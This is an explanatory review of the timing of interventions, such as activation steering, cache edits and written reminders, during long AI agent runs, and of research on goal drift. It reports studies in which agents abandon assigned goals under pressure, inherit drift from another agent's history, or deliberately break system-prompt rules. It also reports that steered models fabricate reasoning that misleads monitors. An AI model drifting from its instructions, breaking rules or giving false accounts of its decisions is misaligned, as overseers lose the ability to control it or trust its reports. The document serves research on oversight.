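# When to Intervene During Long Runs of AI Agents

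## What an agent's run consists of and where one can intervene

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands, edit files or search the web. It works through a task by repeatedly writing some text, calling a tool and reading the result. Some tasks take a few of these cycles and others take more than a hundred. During a run, the agent's operators can change its behaviour through interventions. An intervention changes the model's inputs, activations or outputs but not its weights (the parameters set by training). For example, operators can add an instruction to the text the model reads, alter the numbers it computes internally, or adjust the probabilities it assigns to the next word.

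Much research on interventions is about what to change and how strongly. Timing is a separate question, because the same intervention may have different effects at different moments. Someone who wants a coding agent to stay careful could alter the model's internal numbers to push it towards caution once, while it reads its instructions, or at every word it writes, or only at some words. They could also insert a written reminder between tool calls. The choice matters more in long runs, which leave room for drift, a gradual departure from the instructed goal, plan or character. Altering a model's internal numbers requires access to them, so most of the evidence on that kind of intervention comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models studied have 2 to 70 billion parameters and are weaker than those behind the leading commercial agents.

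### The cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about permissions and the working directory, and finally the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request such as "list the files in this folder". The software carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes to the user instead of calling a tool.

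One cycle of reasoning, tool call and tool result is a step. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the first prompt to the last output. A turn is one message and its reply in a conversation, so a single turn with a coding agent can hold dozens of steps. (Papers on agents often say "turn" where they mean a step.)

Reported run lengths vary between studies. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions with Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code from 43 developers. A request led to 8.8 model calls on average. The median request needed one call after the first, while one in a hundred needed 86 or more. Benchmark tasks run longer. In *AgentServeSim* (2026), the recorded runs on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, had a median of 47 steps and a maximum of 185.

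Few of these steps involve a person. In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code sessions from their own lab and found that finished tool calls triggered a median of 20 times as many model requests as users did. Waiting for the user's next message to correct an agent therefore means missing most of the chances to intervene.

### Activations, prefill, decoding and the cache

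A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model represents it as a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's activation at that layer. In each layer, an attention mechanism first adds information from earlier tokens to the activation, and a small network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a probability for every possible next token.

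Attention is the part that matters for timing, because it is how one token affects later ones inside the model. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes the mechanism. The model computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token it can attend to. The weight on an earlier token j is proportional to exp(q·k<sub>j</sub>/√d), where q is the query, k<sub>j</sub> the key and d the number of entries in each. The output is the weighted average of the values. Changing one token's activation therefore changes both the weight it gets from later tokens and the value it contributes to them. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the change cannot affect anything earlier.

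The model processes all the tokens of its input together in the prefill phase, then writes one token at a time in the decoding phase. The server stores the keys and values of the whole history in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) explains that both phases read from this cache. A coding agent adds a short input to a long stored context at every step.

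Every tool result therefore causes a new prefill. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this an "append prefill", in which the model processes only the new tokens, and treats the opening prompt as the same operation with an empty history. Intervening "at the prompt" or "during prefill" can thus mean intervening once per run or once per step. This ambiguity is easy to miss when reading papers on single prompts, since the two meanings coincide in a chat with one question and one answer. In an agent's run, the number of tokens affected can differ by a factor of fifteen, as the count at the end of this section shows.

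In the median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model read about 119,000 tokens from cache, processed another 875 and wrote 214.

Their data also suggest that some servers discard the cached keys and values of text the model has just written, then process that text again in the next prefill. The token accounts suggest that this happens with Claude models and GPT-5.5, whereas GPT-5.4 mostly kept the stored results. This would matter a lot for an intervention on activations. If someone alters activations only during decoding, and the server then recomputes them from the plain text, the alteration disappears at the next step and only the words it produced remain.

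Servers also evict old cache entries, usually while a person is away reading or thinking. In the *TraceLab* sessions, the cache supplied 95.7% of input tokens, but misses forced the models to reprocess 3.8 times as many tokens as the new input contained. Someone who applied a change once, to the first prompt, would have to apply it again whenever the server rebuilt that part of the cache.

When the context nears the model's limit, the agent replaces its history with a summary, a step called compaction. About one session in ten went through compaction at least once, mostly in the middle of the agent's work. Compaction discards the old activations, and an earlier written correction survives only as far as the summary preserves it.

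### Steering activations

The commonest intervention on activations is steering, which adds a fixed vector to them. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write it in a form that separates timing from strength. Without their indices for layer and position, it is

h' = h + m·α·v

Here h is the activation of one token at the chosen layer, and h' is the activation that replaces it. The steering vector v is a direction that corresponds to some trait, such as caution. The steering strength α sets how far to move along v, and a negative α moves the activation away from the trait. The gate m is 1 if the token is steered and 0 if not. Steering every token the model writes means setting m to 1 throughout decoding. Steering only the first prompt means setting m to 1 for the prompt's tokens and 0 afterward. Rules that choose individual tokens usually work under an intervention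 budget, which limits the share of tokens that can be steered.

The vector comes from contrasting examples. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of opposed prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and took the difference between their activations. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged such differences over many pairs, which gives a more stable direction. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) applied the method to agents. It averaged the activations at the last prompt token over prompts on which a model was likely to call a tool, then subtracted the same average over prompts on which it was not. Adding the resulting vector encourages tool use when α is positive and suppresses it when α is negative.

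Such a vector captures whatever differs between the two sets of examples, which may not be what the researcher intended. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for five agent traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, from prompts written to bring out a high or low degree of each. The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, working in tool-using scenarios of up to five steps. All five vectors mainly changed how far the model acted independently or deferred to the user. The vectors for eagerness to use tools and for risk-taking came from signals that predicted their traits almost equally well, but only the first produced the intended change, while the second just suppressed what the model was already doing.

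Values of α from different papers are not comparable unless the vectors have the same length. Eshraghi and colleagues scale v to length 1, so α is the size of the push. Yap's autonomy vector has length 10.58 and the deference vector 28.54, so an α of 2 means a push of about 21 for autonomy and 57 for deference.

Differences in the total amount of steering also complicate every comparison of timings. If α stays fixed, steering 5,000 tokens delivers a far larger total push than steering 50. Eshraghi and colleagues give each gate the same strength and budget, so that only the choice of tokens varies. Zhu and Zhu, who compare short interventions with long ones, pick the best strength separately for each duration, subject to a limit on lost capability. Their design is closer to what a developer would do, but a difference in its results reflects strength as well as timing.

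Early papers differed in when they steered the model. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* added its vector at the start of the text, while *Steering Llama 2* added its vector at every position after the prompt. Earlier work from 2022, which Subramani (2026) looks back on in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, had tried both on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to make it reproduce a given sentence. Adding the vector in one middle layer at the first position alone scored 99.8 out of 100 for overlap with the target, against 100 for adding it at every position. When the vector was added in all layers, the first position alone scored 91.7. These results showed that adding a vector at one position can shape the text that follows, though reproducing one sentence is very different from keeping an agent on task for 40 steps.

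A carry-over is an effect that remains after the intervention has stopped. It can arise because later tokens attend to altered keys and values in the cache, or because they follow on from words the model would not otherwise have written. Zhu and Zhu name both possibilities and say their experiments cannot separate them.

### Adding text instead

Steering changes the activations of existing tokens, while a written correction adds new tokens. Suppose an agent has begun to edit test files it was told to leave alone, and the software around it appends a message repeating the rule. The model processes the message during prefill, as it would a tool result, and computes keys and values that later tokens can attend to. The message can also name the file in question, whereas a steering vector can only push the model toward a general disposition. Written corrections also work on commercial models whose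 activations are inaccessible.

Codex already changes its instructions this way during runs. Bolin explains that if the permissions or the working directory change, it appends a new message and leaves the old one unchanged. Rewriting the old message would invalidate the cached results for everything after it.

Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing the activation of one existing token can give an attention mechanism exactly the same output as adding one token to the prompt. The proof covers a single attention head with the surrounding context held fixed. Their measurements on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, suggest that the match becomes harder to maintain as the prompt text gets longer or more tokens are steered. These results don't show that a steering vector could replace a paragraph of instructions over a whole run.

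Interventions can also act on the model's output. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) raise the scores of certain candidate tokens just before the model picks the next one. This doesn't require changing the prompt or accessing the model's layers.

### Counting the tokens in a 40-step run

To illustrate the differences in scale, suppose an agent starts from a 2,000-token prompt and works for 40 steps. In each step, it writes 300 tokens and then reads a 700-token tool result. Excluding its closing message to the user, it reads 2,000 + 40 × 700 = 30,000 tokens and writes 40 × 300 = 12,000.

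| Intervention | When it acts | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the first prompt only | Opening prefill | 2,000 |
| Steer all text read | Opening prefill and 40 tool results | 30,000 |
| Steer all text written | Every token of decoding | 12,000 |
| Steer a fifth of the text written | Tokens that a gate selects | 2,400 |
| Add a text correction every five steps | Before steps 5, 10, 15 and so on to 40 | None (8 messages added) |

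The first two rows are both "steering during prefill", but the second applies to fifteen times as many tokens. On a server that discards the stored results for text the model has written and processes that text again, the second row would grow to 42,000 tokens, the entire run.

Steering the first prompt and steering a fifth of the written text affect similar numbers of tokens, but at very different points in the run. The prompt comes before anything the agent does, so all 12,000 written tokens can attend to it, but steering it can influence step 40 only through carry-over. The gate can steer about 60 tokens per step if it spreads them evenly. It can still act in step 40 on a problem that did not exist when the model read the prompt, though steering that late can influence at most the last 300 written tokens.

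The eight corrections are the smallest intervention by count. At 50 tokens each, they would add 400 tokens to the context. The first would come before 10,800 of the 12,000 written tokens, and the last before only 300.

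## How behaviour drifts over long runs

An agent can fail a long task without drifting. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing H steps without a mistake is p<sup>H</sup>. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to calculate the longest task a model can finish with a success rate of s, which is H = ln(s)/ln(p). The chance of a flawless run falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. Errors of this kind give no reason to intervene at one step rather than another, because every step is equally risky.

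Drift develops during a run. A coding agent told to stay out of a directory might obey for 30 steps, then open a file there to check something, and later edit it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift is hard to catch in real time because it builds up from actions that look plausible individually.

The goal may also be missing from the context by then. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where the goal is still present but the model no longer links it to the object it concerns. Compaction is one way a goal can be lost. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that it can silently erase constraints. Strengthening the model's attention to its instructions helps only if they are still in the context.

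### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurements of drift in agents in *Technical Report*. Their agent managed a fictional investment firm's portfolio, using tools to buy and sell stocks. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the context, set a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The simulation then pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as maximising profit. Stakeholders complained by email about poor returns, and news articles praised more profitable rivals, but no message ordered the agent to change its goal. The simulation ran in quarters, each with several tool calls and therefore several steps.

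Every stock suited one goal or the other, so the researchers could measure drift from trades alone. Their score for drift through actions measures how much less of the budget the agent put into goal-aligned stocks under pressure than in a baseline run without pressure. If the agent invested 80% in those stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction measures failure to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

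Researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random seeds each. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four models had drifted after 30 quarters of pressure. Scores for drift in the agents' actions ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" cut the scores sharply.

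In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the competing goal for a while as a means to its real goal, then switch back. This first phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the full context could exceed 100,000 tokens. Longer first phases led to more drift, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had an action score above zero in 240 runs. Across models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. After the switch, agents often bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones.

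Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause by replacing the detour with other text. In one test, they used a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the system prompt explained little. In another, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, as it would if the models were matching patterns in their own history. The researchers call this result only suggestive, because most of its correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. An agent that imitates random strings also can't place trades, and this is scored as maximum drift even though it is different from adopting a rival goal.

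They also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a detour written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet's action scores rose above zero for the first time when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not significant either, but they raised the possibility that a model could pick up drift from another agent's text.

### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

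In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in the same simulation with models released up to late 2025. They first repeated the pressure test, with profit as the goal and 10 seeds. GPT-4o mini drifted, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, stayed at or near zero drift for all 30 quarters.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. Although the original goal was still in the system prompt, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further over the next 10 quarters. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before acting, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned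 to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the takeover followed a 32-quarter detour.

All the takeovers in the pressure test continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so the exact ranking of models may partly depend on that run. The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first while messages urged it to go by medical need, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after a takeover under pressure. Still, the trading results show that a model can pass a 30-quarter test from a clean start and fail once its context contains bad examples.

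### Fading attention to early instructions

One proposed cause of drift is that instructions receive a smaller share of attention as the context fills. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". In each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and checked the answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, compliance fell markedly within eight rounds, and the tested copy began to follow the other copy's instructions.

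They then tracked one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. The share of its attention on the system prompt dropped sharply between turns but stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply. This suggests that attention to the prompt falls when outside text arrives. In an agent's run, most outside text is tool results, so each new result could weaken the instructions' influence a little.

Attention and compliance fell together, which doesn't show that one caused the other. As a partial test, Li and colleagues raised the system prompt's share of attention from π to π<sup>k</sup>, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. Compliance improved, but accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell somewhat. Extra attention can therefore counter drift, but it might do so whatever caused the drift.

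The repeated-token test by Arike and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this idea, in which distance alone weakens the effect of the instructions. It doesn't settle the matter, because Li and colleagues attribute the loss of attention to incoming text that differs from what is already in the context, and a message that repeats one token contains very little such text.

### Imitation of the model's own earlier text

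Language models readily continue patterns in their context, which is why a few worked examples in a prompt can teach them a task. An agent's own history can act as a set of examples too. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured attention in agents working on tasks such as mazes and web shopping. As the history grew, attention to the agent's earlier replies rose steadily, while attention to the system prompt fell. Some of this attention was between matching positions, so that the tenth token of a new reply, for example, attended unusually strongly to tokens around the tenth position of earlier replies.

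If agents do worse because they imitate their own earlier replies, removing those replies should help. Wan and colleagues compared agents that kept their whole history with agents whose history was cut back to the latest round of action and feedback whenever it reached 12 rounds. Averaged over eight environments, the cuts raised Qwen3-8B's score from 54.4 to 68.9, Llama 3.1 8B's from 48.3 to 59.2 and GPT-4o-mini's from 64.6 to 71.1. Scores rose even though the agents lost information about what they had already tried. But the cuts also shortened the context and removed past errors, so the gains cannot be credited to reduced imitation alone.

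Imitation can do harm because models copy their bad replies as well as their good ones. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that, in conversations, models carried forward wrong reasoning about as strongly as correct reasoning. Most failures in those conversations began in an earlier reply.

Menon and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a model's past behaviour outweighs new instructions. They let a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The thinking version of Sonnet 4.5 showed a strong ability to switch, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched at once.

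### Conditioning on errors

Sinha and colleagues used a very simple task to isolate the effect of past mistakes. They gave the model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested here, had a less than even chance of answering every turn correctly through turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, so a constant error rate does not explain the decline.

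To separate the effect of errors from that of length, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. At turn 100, accuracy fell consistently as that share increased. Very large models without thinking, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but less accurate after a faulty one. This is stronger causal evidence than the attention measurements, because the researchers varied the errors while holding the number of turns fixed.

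Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Contextual Drag* that thinking does not always prevent the effect. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong drafts of a solution, told them to check the drafts and asked for a new solution. On competition mathematics, most of the open-weight models lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The strongest commercial models lost less. With one wrong draft on problems from the 2025 AIME contest, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, while the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 18.8%. Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect.

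The two results may differ because the running-total task let a thinking model ignore its old answers, while Cheng and colleagues told models to examine the drafts. An agent debugging its own code is closer to the second situation because it has to look at what it wrote before. It is unclear how often this makes real agents fail. Sinha and colleagues made rough estimates from written descriptions of failures on three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled conditioning on errors.

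### Does drift keep growing?

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the steepest growth in drift. It tested coding agents on 12 requests in a row, with a rule in the system prompt and code comments that argued against it. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, the share of runs in which GPT-5 mini deliberately broke it rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth request, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. Each request exposed the agent to more of these comments, so the growth reflects repeated pressure as well as run length, and there were only ten runs per condition. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also drifted far more readily towards security and privacy than away from them, which looks more like giving way to a value learned in training than forgetting an instruction.

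The opposing view is that drift settles at a stable level. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and described its course as

D<sub>t+1</sub> = D<sub>t</sub> + g(D<sub>t</sub>) + η<sub>t</sub> − δ<sub>t</sub>

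Here D<sub>t</sub> is the divergence at turn t, g is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder. If g pushes high values down and low values up, the divergence settles around a fixed level. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2 7B. The models rewrote a passage over eight turns under increasingly contradictory instructions, and played customers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In both settings, divergence fluctuated within a band and did not keep climbing.

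The evidence that something pulls the models back is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted the line D<sub>t+1</sub> − D<sub>t</sub> = a + b·D<sub>t</sub> and took a negative b as a sign of a restoring force. But values that vary randomly around a fixed average also produce a b close to −1, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. For Llama 3.1 70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so D<sub>t+1</sub> is about 15.5 − 0.05·D<sub>t</sub>. The next value hardly depends on the current one, as one would expect if the model had never drifted from its usual level. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44, which in this equation implies ever-larger swings and no stable level. The data count against rapid growth over eight turns, but they can't show what happens over 40 steps.

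Much longer records exist for persona drift, here a shift away from a model's usual impersonal assistant style. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions with Claude Code and Codex, including one of 9,643 steps. The researchers copied the context at many points and used the copies to ask the model questions, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. Across the sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Text from unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that the shift comes from working on real tasks and not from a slow build-up. Its size is uncertain. The main AI judge put it at 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the five judges disagreed even about its direction. A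 chattier tone is also a much milder change than abandoning a goal.

Some agents break down suddenly instead. *The Horizon Gap* describes results from Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs where it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear link to the context filling up. If they happen at different times, the average over many runs can decline smoothly even though each collapse is sudden.

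On this evidence, drift can follow different patterns. It grows most clearly when something in the context keeps reinforcing it, such as new hostile comments, a longer history of pursuing the wrong goal or a rising share of errors.

### What each pattern predicts about timing

If drift grows steadily, correcting it repeatedly works better than correcting it once at the start, which would do little to reduce drift near the end of the run. Suppose drift rises by the same amount at every step and each correction resets it to zero. Correcting every 5 steps instead of every 20 then cuts the average drift to roughly a quarter.

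Agents' tendency to imitate earlier text is a reason to intervene early, before the context fills with examples of the wrong behaviour. Imitation can also sustain good behaviour. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents under pressure stayed on goal partly by repeating their own first responses. An early intervention could therefore keep working after it stops, through the text it led the agent to write. Later in a run, removing bad text may work better than adding arguments against it, though frequent cuts can lower performance. Wan and colleagues' average score fell from 68.9 to 62.2 when they let the history reach only 2 rounds before each cut instead of 12.

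When behaviour tends to return to a stable level, a sustained correction works better than a single one. Suppose half of any departure from that level remains at the next turn. In the equation that Dongre and colleagues use, a single correction of size δ then loses seven-eighths of its effect after three more turns, while the same correction at every turn eventually lowers the level by 2δ. With a b of −1, as in their data for Llama 3.1 70B, a single correction would have no effect left by the following turn.

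None of these schedules suits sudden collapse. Corrections at fixed times would mostly come when nothing was wrong, and could come too late once a loop had started. An operator would need a way to recognise when a loop starts and intervene then.

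## Intervening while the model reads the prompt

The earliest chance to intervene is during prefill, while the model processes its instructions and before the agent has written anything. An operator who steers only then relies entirely on the effect carrying over to what the agent writes later. Yap's agent study suggests that this can work. Steering during prefill changed how often the agent acted on its own, while the same steering during decoding had no measurable effect. This is surprising because many chat studies change a model's behaviour by steering only the tokens it writes.

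### How a change in the prompt reaches later tokens

Suppose an operator adds a steering vector to one prompt token's activation after layer 20 of a 40-layer model. The token's keys and values in the first 20 layers stay the same because those layers have already processed it. The other 20 layers compute different keys and values from the altered activation, and later tokens that attend to it take in part of the change. These include later prompt tokens, whose own keys and values also shift, so the change has already spread before the model starts writing.

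Steering the last prompt token also has a more direct effect, because the model uses that token's final activation to choose the first word of its reply. In one example from Zhu and Zhu, steering only this token made a model answer a request for drug-synthesis instructions with "Sorry" and then refuse. Steering that begins with the first written token is too late to affect the choice of that token.

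Some newer models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers. These don't store a key and value for every token. Instead, they keep a running state of fixed size and update it after each token. In Gated DeltaNet, the design in Qwen 3.5, the state is a matrix R with the update rule

R<sub>t</sub> = λ<sub>t</sub>·R<sub>t−1</sub>·(I − β<sub>t</sub>·k<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>) + β<sub>t</sub>·v<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>

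Here k<sub>t</sub> and v<sub>t</sub> are the current token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ<sub>t</sub>, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state to keep, and β<sub>t</sub> sets how strongly to write the new entry. The part in brackets erases some of what the state already held for that key. Steering a prompt token changes what the layer writes into R, and every later token reads from R. Later tokens can't look up the steered token separately, as they could in an attention layer, and each update can weaken the change slightly.

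### Steering an agent at different times

Yap ran Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B through 50 scenarios in each of 36 conditions, for 1,800 runs of up to five steps. The model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, it rarely acted on its own. Questions to the user made up 78% of its tool calls, and it made no tool calls in 38% of runs.

The main measure was the number of "proactive" tool calls, meaning all calls except questions to the user. Yap reports effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual runs. A d of 1 is usually considered large. The autonomy vector at α = 2 gave these results:

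| Tokens steered | Questions per run | Proactive calls per run | d for proactive calls | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 | – | 38% |
| All positions | 0.12 | 2.10 | 1.01 | 30% |
| Prefill only | 0.24 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 42% |
| Decoding only | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 38% |

Steering only during prefill added 0.86 proactive calls per run, and steering only during decoding added 0.02. Steering both phases added 1.80, more than the 0.88 expected if the two effects simply summed. So steering during decoding may well have helped, but only when the prompt was steered too. This is uncertain because Yap compared each condition only with the unsteered model. At α = 1, steering both phases had the same effect as steering prefill alone (d = 0.47).

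Stronger prefill steering did more harm than good. At α = 3, 72% of the prefill-only runs had no tool call, compared with 36% when all positions were steered. At α = 5, no run in either condition had a tool call.

For one trait, deference, steering only during prefill did slightly better than steering all positions, with a d of 0.80 against 0.76 at α = 2. This vector, too, made the model act more and ask less. With 50 runs per condition, the margin of error on each d is about 0.4 either way, so the 0.04 gap is too small to support Yap's interpretation that the model settles how deferential to be while it reads the prompt. Comparing values of d can also mislead because d depends on how much runs vary as well as on the size of the effect. With the vector for eagerness to use tools at α = 3, prefill-only steering produced only 1.24 proactive calls per run, against 4.00 when all positions were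 steered, but it had the higher d, 0.56 against 0.39, because runs with all positions steered varied so much.

The same margin of error applies to the decoding-only result. The experiment could easily have missed a true effect of 0.3 or 0.4, though a true effect as large as that of steering all positions is very unlikely. Yap tested decoding-only steering with only one vector, at strengths of 1 and 2. For prefill-only steering, the drop in questions met the p-value threshold of 0.0014 that Yap set to allow for the number of comparisons, but the increase in proactive calls, at 0.002, did not.

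The measures are also crude. They count tool calls without checking whether the calls were sensible, and a run with no tool calls gets the top score on the separate yes-or-no measure of autonomy.

Yap concludes that the model commits to a course of action during prefill and carries the decision forward in its recurrent state. The experiment can't show that the recurrent state carries it, because one in four of the model's layers uses ordinary attention. The autonomy vector acts at layer 22, with five attention layers above it, so their cache could have carried some or all of the effect.

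### Tool decisions that precede the reasoning

If a model decides whether to act before it writes anything, steering the written tokens might come too late. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early decisions in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They recorded activations just before the first reasoning token and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from those activations whether the model would call a tool.

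The probe's score is how often it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 50%. The probe scored over 90% for both models on two benchmarks, and over 95% in three of the four combinations. Its accuracy dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time, though agreement was lower for a third model, GPT-OSS-20B.

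These results show that a model's activations often contain a strong leaning before it starts to reason, but not that the reasoning is irrelevant. In some test cases, the model had no tool that suited the request, or no tools at all. A probe could do well on these by detecting how obvious the answer is.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then tried to change the decision with a steering vector, which they built by contrasting the early activations for cases with and without a tool call. At the highest strength, on the When2Call benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B against tool use stopped 49% of the calls it would have made, and steering it towards tool use produced a call in 62% of the cases that had none. Steering had less effect on GLM-Z1-9B on this benchmark, at 11% and 21%, but the figures rose to 58% and 79% on the other benchmark, where the researchers used larger multipliers. A vector for an unrelated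 true-or-false distinction changed no decisions.

Steering also changed the reasoning. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B's average reasoning grew from 537 tokens to 741 when steering stopped a tool call, and from 208 to 477 when it failed to stop one. Two AI judges compared the steered and unsteered replies. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering had induced a call, and in 53 of these the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to justify it. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, but the steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

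Intervening on activations can therefore mislead anyone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning. The intervention can change what the agent does, and the written reasoning may then contain a plausible but false explanation for it.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of steering while the model reads the prompt. The vector came from activations before the reasoning, but the researchers applied it during both prefill and decoding. Steering the prompt alone might have changed fewer decisions. With reasoning turned off, the same steering changed far fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions, 18% instead of 49% against tool use and 29% instead of 62% towards it. If the reasoning merely justified a fixed decision, turning it off should have made little difference, so part of the effect may have come from steering hundreds of reasoning tokens.

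The experiment also covered single decisions. In a long run, the agent makes a new decision after every tool result, so each step has its own moment before the reasoning begins.

### Editing the cache once

Instead of steering the prompt and letting the changes flow into the cache, an operator can edit the cache directly. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, let the model process the prompt normally, then change the stored key and value of its final token in every layer:

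K' = K + c<sub>k</sub>·s<sub>k</sub>

V' = V + c<sub>v</sub>·s<sub>v</sub>

The vectors s<sub>k</sub> and s<sub>v</sub> come from pairs of prompts, as in ordinary steering. One prompt in each pair contained worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the other contained the same examples with only the answers. The coefficients c<sub>k</sub> and c<sub>v</sub> set the strength of the steering. The model normally uses the last prompt token to choose its first word before that token's cache entry can be edited. The method therefore adds a neutral token, such as a line break, after the prompt. The model processes this extra token with the edited cache and starts its reply from there.

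Editing the value shifts a later token's attention output by w·c<sub>v</sub>·s<sub>v</sub>, where w is that token's attention weight on the edited position. Editing the key changes w. Before the weights are scaled to sum to one, it multiplies the position's weight by exp(c<sub>k</sub>·q·s<sub>k</sub>/√d), so small changes to a key can have large effects. In tests with Llama 3.2 1B, the best coefficient was about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values.

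Ordinary steering at many layers can become too strong, because the change made at one layer carries into the next, which adds its own. Cache entries don't pass through the layers again, so an edit in one layer doesn't alter the stored entries in another. Belitsky and colleagues argue that this eliminates the build-up. It removes direct build-up, but later tokens still read the edited entries and store altered keys and values of their own, so some indirect build-up remains possible.

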